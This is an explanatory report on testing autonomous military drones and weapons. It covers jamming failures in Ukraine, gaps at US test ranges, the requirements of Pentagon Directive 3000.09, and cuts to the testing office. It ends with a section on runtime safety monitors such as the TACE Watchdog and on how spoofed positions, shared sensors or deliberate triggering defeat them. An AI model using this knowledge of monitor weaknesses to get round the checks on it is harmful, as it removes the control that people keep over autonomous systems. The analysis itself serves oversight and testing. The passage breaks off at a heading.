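Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, small reconnaissance helicopters, early in the war that began in 2022. Four people familiar with the matter said the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. Anduril delivered a redesigned model, the Ghost X, in December 2023, and Prior said the new model had proved that the company had applied the earlier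 lessons.

Anduril also sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. The Altius has wings and can carry out surveillance or attack a target. The Bitcoin Pulse's *Australia and Anduril* (2026), an anonymous blog critical of the company, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine's Security Service stopped using the Altius in 2024 because jamming made it lose contact and miss. But Britain's Ministry of Defence told Reuters that Ukraine's navy was satisfied with a later delivery, and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has said that Altius drones destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Ukrainian armed forces keep weapon performance secret, so outsiders cannot check either account against a count of missions and hits.

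Anduril wrote in reply to its critics that Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war, when electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). This is the best-known number, and it describes drones in general, though people sometimes read it as the hit rate of the Altius. It can't describe the Ghost either, because the company used the Ghost for reconnaissance.

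At a hit rate of 10 to 15 per cent, an army needs about seven to ten drones for every hit. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, because the drone no longer depends on a steady radio link or a skilled pilot. CSIS adds that the strikes are not very precise. If a hit includes landing somewhere near the target, the rates with and without autonomous navigation may not measure quite the same thing.

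These figures are a good argument for giving drones more autonomy under jamming, despite the extra testing it requires.

### Test results that expire

A test of a wing's strength stays useful for decades, but a test against jamming can become outdated when the enemy changes the jamming after seeing how the drone responds. If Ukrainian drones use one radio frequency, Russian units can jam it. If the drones switch to another, the jammers can follow or cover a wider band. The drones might then navigate by camera, and the Russians might use smoke or decoys.

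Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each month that the enemy introduces something that defeats a particular drone. A successful test then has an 80 per cent chance of still being valid after one month, 26 per cent after six months and 7 per cent after a year. If it takes a year to arrange the test, analyse the results and deliver the drone, soldiers will probably receive one that no longer works as tested. Flying more test missions in the first month would not help, because they would show only how the drone copes with that month's jamming.

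The drone's software also changes. Prior said that Anduril's teams work beside soldiers and "push software updates in real time". This is probably the only way to keep up, but each update produces a version that nobody has fully tested. CSIS says that target-recognition software also needs continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy gets better at hiding. A change by either side can therefore make a test result out of date.

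Some test results stay valid longer than others. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the jamming 100 times more strongly. If testers find that the drone keeps its link until the jamming is 50 times stronger than the operator's signal, engineers can calculate that it will lose contact about 1.4 kilometres from that jammer. If the enemy quadruples the jammer's power, engineers can work out without another test that the distance doubles to about 2.8 kilometres.

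A report only that the drone passed would not be enough for this calculation. Measuring the point at which a system fails is therefore more useful than showing that it survives one fixed level of jamming. But if the enemy switches to a different kind of signal, such as a fake satellite-positioning signal, the figure of 50 no longer applies.

### Why American ranges cannot reproduce it

The obvious remedy is to test the drones under heavy jamming at home before sending them abroad. But in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission must approve tests that interfere with satellite navigation or communications signals, and the military has its own rules, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025).

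The regulators have good reason to be careful, because a jammer can block satellite navigation far beyond the edge of a test range. The satellites' signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very faint on arrival, so they are easily drowned out. In open air, a jammer with 100 times the power can affect aircraft ten times as far away, over an area 100 times as large. That disruption may be acceptable to an army at war, but not at a test range near civilian air routes.

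Test ranges also lack equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the testing office's annual report, found that no US range had enough radar, satellite navigation and data link jammers, or enough kinds of them, to imitate those of a major military power. It also found that ranges could not frequently jam and spoof satellite navigation at several sites at once, partly because of aviation rules. Many ranges lacked instruments to record all the radio signals in a test, so testers often could not work out why a system had failed. The office has since lost expertise in electronic warfare through staff cuts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

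Testers can avoid the permission problem by simulating the jamming inside the aircraft, as in the CODE trials. However, this does not test the drone's antenna and radio, which a strong signal may affect in ways the programmers did not expect.

A trial in Alaska in June 2025 showed that many manufacturers had little experience of jamming. Albon reports that the DIU invited five companies to bring drones and radios to a remote range near Fort Wainwright for four days of simulated electronic warfare. Most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. They struggled at first to follow routes and track targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Several improved by the end. The DIU had wanted to see whether the companies could come back with a better solution the next day, which is useful to know because their products will face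 changing jamming.

The DIU wanted such tests to become routine. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the Alaska trial, said engineers should work alongside soldiers and test in the field "all the time". A new team called the Range Strike Group began looking for ways to give more companies access to test ranges, starting with a list of the rules that limited access. The DIU also launched Project G.I., a prize competition for drones that were ready to use where communications were poor. Selected companies would demonstrate their products with military operators, and some would then compete for funding or contracts.

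The ranges themselves have improved more slowly. In the following year's edition of its report, DOT&E still called for more jammers of more kinds. It also asked for permanent test areas with their own allocated radio frequencies and "continuously updated" stand-ins for enemy systems. The last request matters most for drones, because results from a range that imitates last year's jamming are already becoming outdated. Work was also under way on a network linking ranges in different places, which would allow larger exercises but would not supply the missing jammers.

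### Anduril's reply

In November 2025, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal published their reports on Anduril within days of each other. Besides the problems with the boats and the early Ghosts, they described several failures in tests. Reuters found that an Altius had nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that month, and that a second had spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. A Ghost X also spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at an exercise in Germany.

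Anduril answered with an essay, *How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built*, which mainly argued that tests exist to expose faults. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote, explaining that more than 200 engineers at six sites carry out thousands of tests a year. It said the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of these tests and accused the press of presenting them without context. It also suggested that the stories came from its competitors.

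The company then gave examples of faults that it had found and fixed. Chomsky's account covers the main ones:

- In an Altius trial, a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers stopped the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew successfully two days later.
- Engineers found the cause of the Ghost X's spin, which Anduril told Reuters was a rotor problem, and fixed it. Soldiers then used the drone successfully in the exercise.
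- Several boats needed towing because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. Anduril argued that large trials combine systems built on different assumptions, so they are the right place for such problems to appear.
- In Ukraine, engineers worked almost continuously alongside military units. They used what they learned to redesign the Ghost, and the new model met its performance standards both there and in US government electronic-warfare tests.

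Anduril also pointed out that thirteen US Army units had flown the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and said they praised its reliability. It argued that an "85 percent solution" available today is much better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

Others made the same case. Hart, in *Yes Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, argued that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield, and that testing to failure helped the United States to outpace the Soviet Union in the Cold War. (Hart wrote a book with the chief technology officer of Palantir, another defence technology company.)

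### When a failed trial is good news

Anduril's general point is right. A programme whose tests never fail is probably testing only what its engineers already know will work. But a failure can also mean that someone skipped an easier test, and a later fix doesn't show whether that happened.

One way to judge the May trial is to ask whether a cheaper test could have found the fault earlier. If the boats idled because of an effect that needed 30 real boats, such as radio interference between them, the trial was useful. If the cause was a wrong setting, as the sailors' demand to correct the configuration suggests, a bench test with the actual software might have found it in an afternoon. Anduril is right that a large trial tests different companies' assumptions against each other, but a simulator can do that too, without any boats having to be towed.

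It also matters whether the testers had prepared for the failure. A crew that expects boats to stop will have enough vessels ready to collect them. In June, a support boat's captain ended up in the water, and the Navy added safety procedures only afterwards. Whoever was to blame, that accident is hard to defend as a planned way to learn.

A repair needs its own evidence. Suppose the fault in the Altius launch tube affected one launch in ten. Even if the engineers had fixed nothing, the next launch would have had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it. To show from launches alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fault no longer occurred that often, they would need 29 launches in a row without it. One successful launch is much better evidence if the engineers could produce the fault at will before the repair and could not afterwards. Anduril says it identified the fault, which is encouraging,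 but a single flight adds little to that.

The phrase "tiny fraction" is less informative than it seems, because tests vary so much in difficulty. A company that fails five of 5,000 tests has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. But if 4,980 of those were routine checks and all five failures came in the 20 tests with jamming or large groups, it failed a quarter of the tests that most resembled combat. Prior told Reuters that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but gave no details of the results, and Reuters could not determine how many of the drone's test flights had failed.

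GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, offers a useful standard for this kind of rapid development. It wants testers involved in planning a programme from the start, repeated tests using detailed digital models of the product, and continuing advice from users. Anduril's work with Ukrainian soldiers fits the last of these well. The sailors' report suggests that communication with users was worse in the boat trials.

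The timing of a failure matters most. Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, a newsletter by an author with a military background, accepts that failed tests are normal but objects to companies selling a product as ready for battle and then excusing its failures as part of development. Anduril had already described the Altius as battle-ready and sent hundreds to Ukraine, according to Reuters, when the two crashed at Eglin. Those tests may have involved new uses or new versions, in which case the crashes are weak evidence about the drones already delivered. If the tests involved the standard model, the crashes are evidence that earlier testing had missed something.

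Anduril's argument is hardest to defend for the first Ghosts in Ukraine, because they failed when soldiers needed them. Jamming was a familiar threat, as DARPA had been testing software for aircraft without radio contact or satellite navigation since 2017, though the intensity of Russian jamming may have surprised everyone, as Prior said. A few flights over hilly ground with satellite navigation switched off could have shown how the drone's flight plans depended on it, even though they would not have reproduced the Russian jamming.

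## The American rule on realistic testing and the office that checks it

Since 2012, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has required weapons with autonomous functions to work against an enemy who adapts, as the Russian jammers did. It covers armed drones, missiles that can pick out their own targets, and air defences such as Patriot. It does not cover mines, the ICRC's plainest example of an unpredictable weapon, or unarmed machines such as the Ghost.

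The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), stood for ten years until a rewritten *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it. Both require verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. Under the 2023 text, this work has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon:

- functions as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures"
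- completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks its operator
- is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do

The 2012 text stated that testing would "ensure" these outcomes. The newer wording is more accurate, because no test can ensure how a weapon will behave against tactics an enemy has not yet chosen. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is enough. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and leaves a senior official to oversee how thresholds are set.

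Officials could claim to have met the directive with very different amounts of testing, depending on the threshold they choose. If they accept one unintended attack in 100 and want 80 per cent confidence, about 160 random trials without such an attack are enough. If they accept one in 10,000 and want 99 per cent confidence, they need about 46,000.

### What testers can measure

Most of the requirements have a part that testers can measure and a part that someone has to judge:

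| Requirement in the 2023 directive | What testers can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stay within the intended "timeframe and geographic area" | Minutes and metres in each trial | Whether the trials resemble real use |
| Engineers can "rapidly" reprogram the software on new data | Hours from new data to a working update | How fast is fast enough |
| Changes have not degraded "critical safety features" | Results of the same tests before and after | Which features are critical |
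| The weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" | Time a team playing the enemy needs to defeat it | Whether a real enemy would do better |
| Operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | How often they catch planted errors | What level is appropriate |

A fixed programme of jamming does not meet the fourth requirement, because a script cannot adapt. Testers could instead give a team of engineers a copy of the weapon and a month to defeat it. This would produce a real measurement, but only of how the weapon performed against that team in that month.

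The last requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is the vaguest. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. A Patriot operator with ten seconds to question a label on a screen exercises some judgement, but the directive gives no way to decide whether it is enough.

The directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed, arising from how a system's parts interact. Testers can search for such behaviour but cannot show that none remains.

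### Who has to approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. They check, among other things, that testing has covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

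Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they target objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements, but the officials who conduct the review don't have to confirm that the testing was adequate.

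The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's section on testing.

### Retesting after changes

Software updates can make earlier test results unreliable, so both versions of the directive require retesting. The 2012 version calls for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests on the new software to check that what worked before still works. The 2023 version calls for the best available methods, with automated tools wherever feasible.

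Testers must also look for new operating states and for changes in the "state transition matrix", a table of the ways a system can move from one state to another. Lost-link software with four states (flying the mission, waiting, returning and landing) has 12 possible transitions. Adding a fifth state, such as circling a backup airfield, gives testers eight more to consider.

Repeating old tests finds only the faults that those tests can reveal. The Fire Scout, for example, could have passed its 2003 lost-link trial again with the 2010 fault still in its software. Retraining a machine-learning program that recognises targets may also change its response to thousands of images without adding a state or a transition, so the table would look the same.

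The two versions also differ on who decides when to retest. The 2012 version required testing for every new or revised system state, while the 2023 version makes this testing subject to direction from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. This allows testers to skip trivial changes, but it works only if the office has enough people to tell which changes are trivial.

### When communications fail

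Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 directive required that such a weapon, if it was on an uncrewed vehicle and lost contact, not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an operator had not already chosen. Testers could check this by cutting the link, presenting a new target and seeing whether the weapon attacked it.

The 2023 text omits that sentence and instead lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. The practical change is smaller than it looks, because a weapon that chooses its own targets whenever its communications link fails has an autonomous mode and so normally needs the senior review. Under the 2012 rules, senior officials could already approve a weapon that did not meet the restriction.

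The general rule about stopping or consulting the operator still applies. A weapon without a link cannot contact its operator, so it has to stop if it can no longer complete an attack as its commander intended. But neither version sets a time limit for lost contact or a minimum number of link failures to test. A false command is harder to handle than a lost link, because software that accepts the command as genuine registers normal contact, and nothing triggers a stop.

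### Advice on how to test

The directive specifies what programmes must establish but gives very little detail on how to do it. The Pentagon's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems suggests methods and includes the advice on coverage and simulation described earlier. It is guidance, so a programme can depart from it without breaking a rule.

The guidebook lists some problems that remain unsolved, including untestable requirements, simulators that are hard to connect and learned components whose choices even detailed recordings may not explain. A programme could follow all the guidebook's advice and still have these problems. The directive's requirement for "sufficient confidence" is itself untestable until someone attaches a number to it.

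### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year. It does not specify which testing requirements to keep. Its general policy favours "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

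The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this demands more than the directive does, since testers would have to examine conditions the designers never planned for. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. These were to be reviewed before publication "where appropriate", so some of the methods may stay secret.

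It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate*, published the week the 90 days ran out, treated the revision as still to come. No new text appears to have become public by early December, but the memorandum did not require publication, so the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to the rule, though it may no longer be in force.

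Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the "compressed" timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country would expel American forces.

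Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first. They have good reason to want reliable weapons, but so did the Army before 2003, and it still did not fix known problems with the Patriot missile system.

The directive's 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it permits such weapons if they pass the required reviews. This is less strict than a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

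### The Senate's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the testing requirements into law, making them harder to remove. The bill's provisions largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a proposal by two senior Democrats.

Liang reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. Each weapon would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's much looser version would tell the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues.

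The committee sent its bill to the full Senate on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Liang thought that summer that the provisions might not pass, and it is not clear whether they have survived. They would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. The same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

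### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge its operational tests. Under the 2023 directive, the office oversees standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them. It also approves the test plans for major programmes and any others it chooses to oversee.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He said an internal review had found functions that made it harder for the Pentagon to get the best weapons to troops quickly. Breaking Defense reported that he expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

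The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The office also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list, leaving 83. There were about 1.6 programmes for each civilian employee before the cuts and about 2.8 for each post after them, so the workload per person rose by roughly 70 per cent.

Some of the 90 removals were programmes that had ended or merged with others. The removals that could matter are those where officials decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The directive's testing requirements still apply to these weapons, but DOT&E no longer checks that their developers have met them.

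Congress asked GAO, its audit office, to examine the effects of the cuts, and GAO concluded in June 2026 that they "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The officials who assess individual programmes said they had been given more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises several questions for Congress. One is whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route, which bypasses much of the usual process. This could particularly affect autonomous weapons, since their buyers are often in a hurry. Another is whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, now manages this data, which engineers need to check simulators against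 past trials.

GAO's findings, based on staffing records, other documents and interviews, are good evidence that the office can check less than before. They do not show that a faulty weapon has reached troops as a result, though a year would be a short time for such a case to come to light.

A separate GAO report in October found that programmes do not necessarily follow their rules. Officials said the Pentagon's AI projects did not always follow its own guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

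### Speed and independent checks

People can die when testing is slow, because soldiers go without a useful weapon until it ends. In a war like Ukraine's, the enemy may also have changed its jamming by then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that even a new policy on this technology would be out of date within six months.

The Pentagon is moving quickly to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for this purpose in September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The milestones Vincent lists concern careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

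Skipping a test can lose more time than it saves. Suppose an independent test of a new drone takes four months and finds any serious fault, which engineers then need two months to repair. Without the test, the fault appears in service and grounds the whole fleet for a year. If the chance of such a fault is *p*, the average delay is 4 + 2*p* months with the test and 12*p* months without it. Testing is therefore faster on average when *p* is above 40 per cent.

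*p* might well exceed that figure for new software that nobody has flown under jamming, but probably would not for a small update to a proven autopilot. The calculation also includes only time. Possible deaths from the fault are a reason to test at a lower value of *p*, while possible deaths from not having the drone are a reason to require a higher one.

Cutting DOT&E's staff is also a poor way to shorten tests. Preparing the range, flying and analysing results would take up most of the four months, and having fewer reviewers does not speed up that work. Programmes that leave the oversight list no longer have to wait for the office to approve their test plans, but those that remain may wait longer because each reviewer has more plans to read.

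Independent evaluators are useful mainly because the people running a programme have more to lose from a delay than from a fault that appears years later, when they may have moved to other jobs. But evaluators can also come under pressure, as they did over the Patriot software in 2006, and a smaller office with less expertise would find that pressure harder to resist.

Neither side can yet say how often independent testing catches a serious fault that a weapon's own developers have missed. The Senate committee's proposed register of failures and near misses would help answer that. If investigators traced each failure back to earlier tests, they could see which faults a longer or more independent test would probably have found.

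## How much independent action to allow

Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon will stay within the limits its commander intends, but does not specify how wide those limits should be. A drone whose only permitted response to a problem is to fly home needs far less testing than one that may choose among dozens of responses, though it may also achieve far less. Several methods are meant to give a machine more freedom without requiring testers to check everything it might do.

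### The argument for a wide autonomous envelope

The case for giving a machine wide freedom of action runs as follows:

1. A wider set of permitted actions contains better responses than a narrow one.
2. A machine that is cut off from its operator needs those responses, because nobody can tell it what to do.
3. A machine with a narrow script fails in conditions its designers did not foresee, and an enemy can easily anticipate what it will do.
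4. Armed forces should therefore give such machines a wide autonomous envelope.

Part of this follows from simple mathematics, since the best of thirty options cannot be worse than the best of three if the thirty include the three. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concluded that autonomy could improve the quality and speed of urgent decisions and make new missions possible. It listed intermittent communications and the need for rapid decisions among the problems that autonomy eases, and urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster.

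*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) argues that designers cannot script the right response to every condition, because the table of responses would be "intractably large". An autonomous system works out its response when a situation arises, so it can act in conditions that no table includes.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) describe a tension between the need for people to trust a weapon to do what they consider right and the need for the weapon to respond flexibly to conditions that nobody predicted. They list "dangerous predictability" among the problems to solve, because an enemy could find and exploit the weaknesses of a simple, brittle system.

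Even if all of this is true, it does not justify allowing a system a wide range of independent action. Feldman and colleagues do not recommend that either. They expect competition between states to push people out of combat decisions unless a treaty prevents it, but they lean towards regulation and prohibition, and write that "the only winning move is not to play". To avoid dangerous predictability, they recommend building several models and replacing them regularly, because they worry that armed forces will all rely on the one best model for a task, which an enemy could obtain and study. An armed force could follow this advice without giving any model more independence.

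A machine can also be hard for an enemy to predict without surprising its user. For example, a drone that loses contact could pick at random from ten tested routes home. Its user would expect it to return by one of the ten, while an enemy who can ambush only one route would choose the right one a tenth of the time.

The need for better responses also depends on the mission. Flying home after losing contact is a good rule in peacetime but useless under constant jamming.

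### Three responses or thirty

Each further action that a system may take independently creates more possible situations, including some that nobody has tested. Scheidt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. The table of possible situations is too large for anyone to write a complete script, and for the same reason test engineers cannot write a complete list of requirements to check.

Suppose a patrol drone watches a supply road and sometimes loses contact. The narrow version may then fly home, circle at a holding point or land. The wide version adds 27 specialised responses, such as hiding behind a ridge, following a suspicious vehicle or flying towards another drone to pass on a message. In this example, each basic response works in half of all situations and each specialised one in a tenth, independently of the others. Testers have 300 flights and divide them equally among the responses.

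| | 3 responses | 30 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which no response works | 12.5 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Possible switches from one response to another | 6 | 870 |
| Test flights for each response | 100 | 10 |
| Failure rate that flawless tests of one response cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence | 3 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Chance that an enemy can exploit at least one response, if each has a 2 per cent chance of a suitable flaw | 6 per cent | 45 per cent |

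The top row strongly favours the wide version, but it shows only whether a good response exists, not whether the drone will choose it. If the narrow version picks a bad response 2 per cent of the time when a good one is available, it fails in 14.3 per cent of all situations. The wide version does better only if it picks badly less than 13.6 per cent of the time when a good response is available. This may be difficult, because the drone has to recognise which of thirty responses suits a situation that its designers may never have imagined. With ten flights for each response, the testers will have little idea how often it chooses well.

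Designers can choose a number of responses between three and thirty. The first specialised response covers a further 1.25 per cent of all situations and adds six switches between responses to test. The last covers only a further 0.08 per cent and adds 58. With ten responses in total, the share of situations in which nothing works would fall to 6 per cent, with 90 switches to test instead of 870. Real responses are less independent than these figures assume, and a response that prevents a collision with an airliner is worth having however rarely the drone needs it. But designers should be able to say which situations each new response is for, rather than adding it only because more options seem better.

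### A simple monitor over complex software

Another approach is to leave the complex software free to choose, and to stop the machine from carrying out dangerous choices. This is runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately checked monitor takes over when a limit is about to be crossed. It has four parts:

1. A complex controller, which may include learned software, runs the machine in ordinary conditions.
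2. A monitor repeatedly measures how close the machine is to a limit.
3. A simple backup controller can bring the machine to a safe state, for example by braking hard.
4. A switching rule hands control to the backup while it still has room to act, and sets out when the complex controller may have control back.

For a driverless supply truck, the limit might be that it must never hit an obstacle. The monitor has to know how much road the truck needs to stop:

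*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* + *e*

Here *v* is the truck's speed, *a* is how quickly the brakes slow it, *t* is the delay before they take hold, and *e* is the largest possible error in the measured distance to the obstacle. Suppose the truck is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Braking then takes 400/10, or 40 metres. If the monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second and the brakes need another half a second to respond, the truck covers up to 12 metres before it starts to slow. A possible measuring error of 3 metres brings the total to 55 metres, so the monitor brakes as soon as the measured gap falls to that distance, whatever command the complex software has given. At half the speed, it brakes at 19 metres.

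The monitor's decision depends on only two measurements, speed and distance, so engineers can test it as thoroughly as they test anti-lock brakes. They can also build up statistical evidence much faster. Suppose the complex software brings the truck too close to an obstacle on one trip in 100, and the monitor or the brakes then fail one time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the truck collides on one trip in a million. Testers would need about three million clean trips to demonstrate that rate directly. They could instead watch 300 ordinary trips and then drive the truck at foam obstacles 30,000 times, which would be far quicker.

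However, a monitor can make a machine useless. If this monitor treated the truck ahead as a stationary obstacle, trucks driving 50 metres apart in a convoy at 20 metres per second would set it off immediately. Designers could make the monitor account for that truck's movement, but each improvement of this kind requires more measurements and assumptions, which makes the monitor more like the complex software it is supposed to check.

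### The TACE watchdog

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the network for the CODE trials, also built a monitor to keep autonomous drones from doing anything dangerous on a test range. Its name, TACE, stands for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments.

The central part of TACE is the Watchdog, a program that runs on the drone. Before a test, the test director lists the limits, such as the edges of the range, a minimum distance from other aircraft and a maximum bank angle, and chooses a response to each violation. During the flight, the Watchdog compares the drone's reported position and movement with these limits. If the drone breaks one, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and sends its own commands to the autopilot, for example to circle at a safe point. The director can then decide whether to continue the test.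 People on the ground can also fly the drone through its ordinary radio link.

The Watchdog responds to a violation after it happens, so the director has to set each limit with room to spare. A drone that crosses the software boundary head-on at 15 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a turning radius of 40 metres, travels another 55 metres outward before it is flying parallel to the boundary. The software boundary therefore has to be at least 55 metres inside the real one.

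The first flights took place at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland, where Scheidt and colleagues set up situations that would lead a drone's software to break its limits. They report that the Watchdog prevented unsafe actions. The Watchdog was on the drone, so it did not need a reliable link to the ground. When the link worked, safety messages had priority, so an emergency stop would wait for at most one ordinary data message.

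*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes later flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California with the Lynx, a small hand-launched drone. The engineers put the Watchdog and the autonomy software on separate processors, so that a crash in one could not disable the other. They flew ten scenarios of increasing difficulty, including lost links, excessive banking and flights towards forbidden areas.

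In one scenario, two Lynx drones searched together for a simulated vehicle. The drone that found it sent the position to the other, which flew over to help and came too close. Both drones had followed a sensible search plan, but the plan had brought them together. The Watchdogs stopped the search and sent the drones to different holding points. Sending both to the same point could have brought them too close again.

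These flights are good evidence that the switching mechanism works on real aircraft, but weaker evidence that it makes an autonomous drone safe, because the testers provoked only violations they had already listed. What Scheidt and colleagues call "guaranteed safe testing" cannot guarantee safety against a hazard missing from that list.

The Navy also used a version of TACE at Webster Field, the Maryland airfield from which the Fire Scout took off in 2010, to keep drones inside a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace. This version ran on the ground and advised the operator, so the drone did not need another processor. That is cheaper and simpler, but it would not have stopped the Fire Scout, because its operators could have seen a warning but would have had no link to the aircraft to act on it.

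### When the monitor has the wrong information

A monitor enforces a limit correctly only if its model of the world is correct. The truck's 55-metre stopping distance applies to a dry road. On ice, the truck might slow by only 2 metres per second each second and need 115 metres to stop. Even if its software worked exactly as specified, a monitor still set for a dry road would brake 55 metres from the obstacle, and the truck would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

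Shared sensors are another weakness. The estimate of one collision in a million trips holds only if the complex software and the monitor fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, and mud on its lens hides an obstacle from both on one trip in 1,000, collisions will be at least a thousand times as frequent as estimated. Giving the monitor its own radar would help, though both sensors might still fail in heavy dust or miss a hidden ditch.

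The engineers at Edwards separated the processors, but the Watchdog still relied on position and movement data from the drone itself. If an enemy spoofed the drone's satellite navigation so that its reported position was 300 metres too far east, the Watchdog would enforce every boundary 300 metres from where it should be. Enemies can thus mislead a monitor with the same kind of distorted information that Lutz and colleagues warn may cause an autonomous system to make bad decisions.

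An enemy might also set off the monitor on purpose. If a drone always retreats when another aircraft comes within 100 metres, an enemy could fly a cheap drone at it to drive it away from whatever it was watching, much as an intruder could keep the depot drone from landing. An unnecessary interruption matters less on a test range, where people can try again, than in combat, where it may be what the enemy wants.

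Some limits are also too hard for a simple monitor to check. It can compare a position with a boundary, but to enforce "never attack an ambulance" it would have to recognise ambulances, including muddy, damaged or unmarked ones. That would take software about as complex as the software that selects targets. Runtime assurance is therefore much better at limiting where a machine goes, how fast it moves and how long it operates than at checking whether it has identified objects correctly.

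### Approval one task at a time

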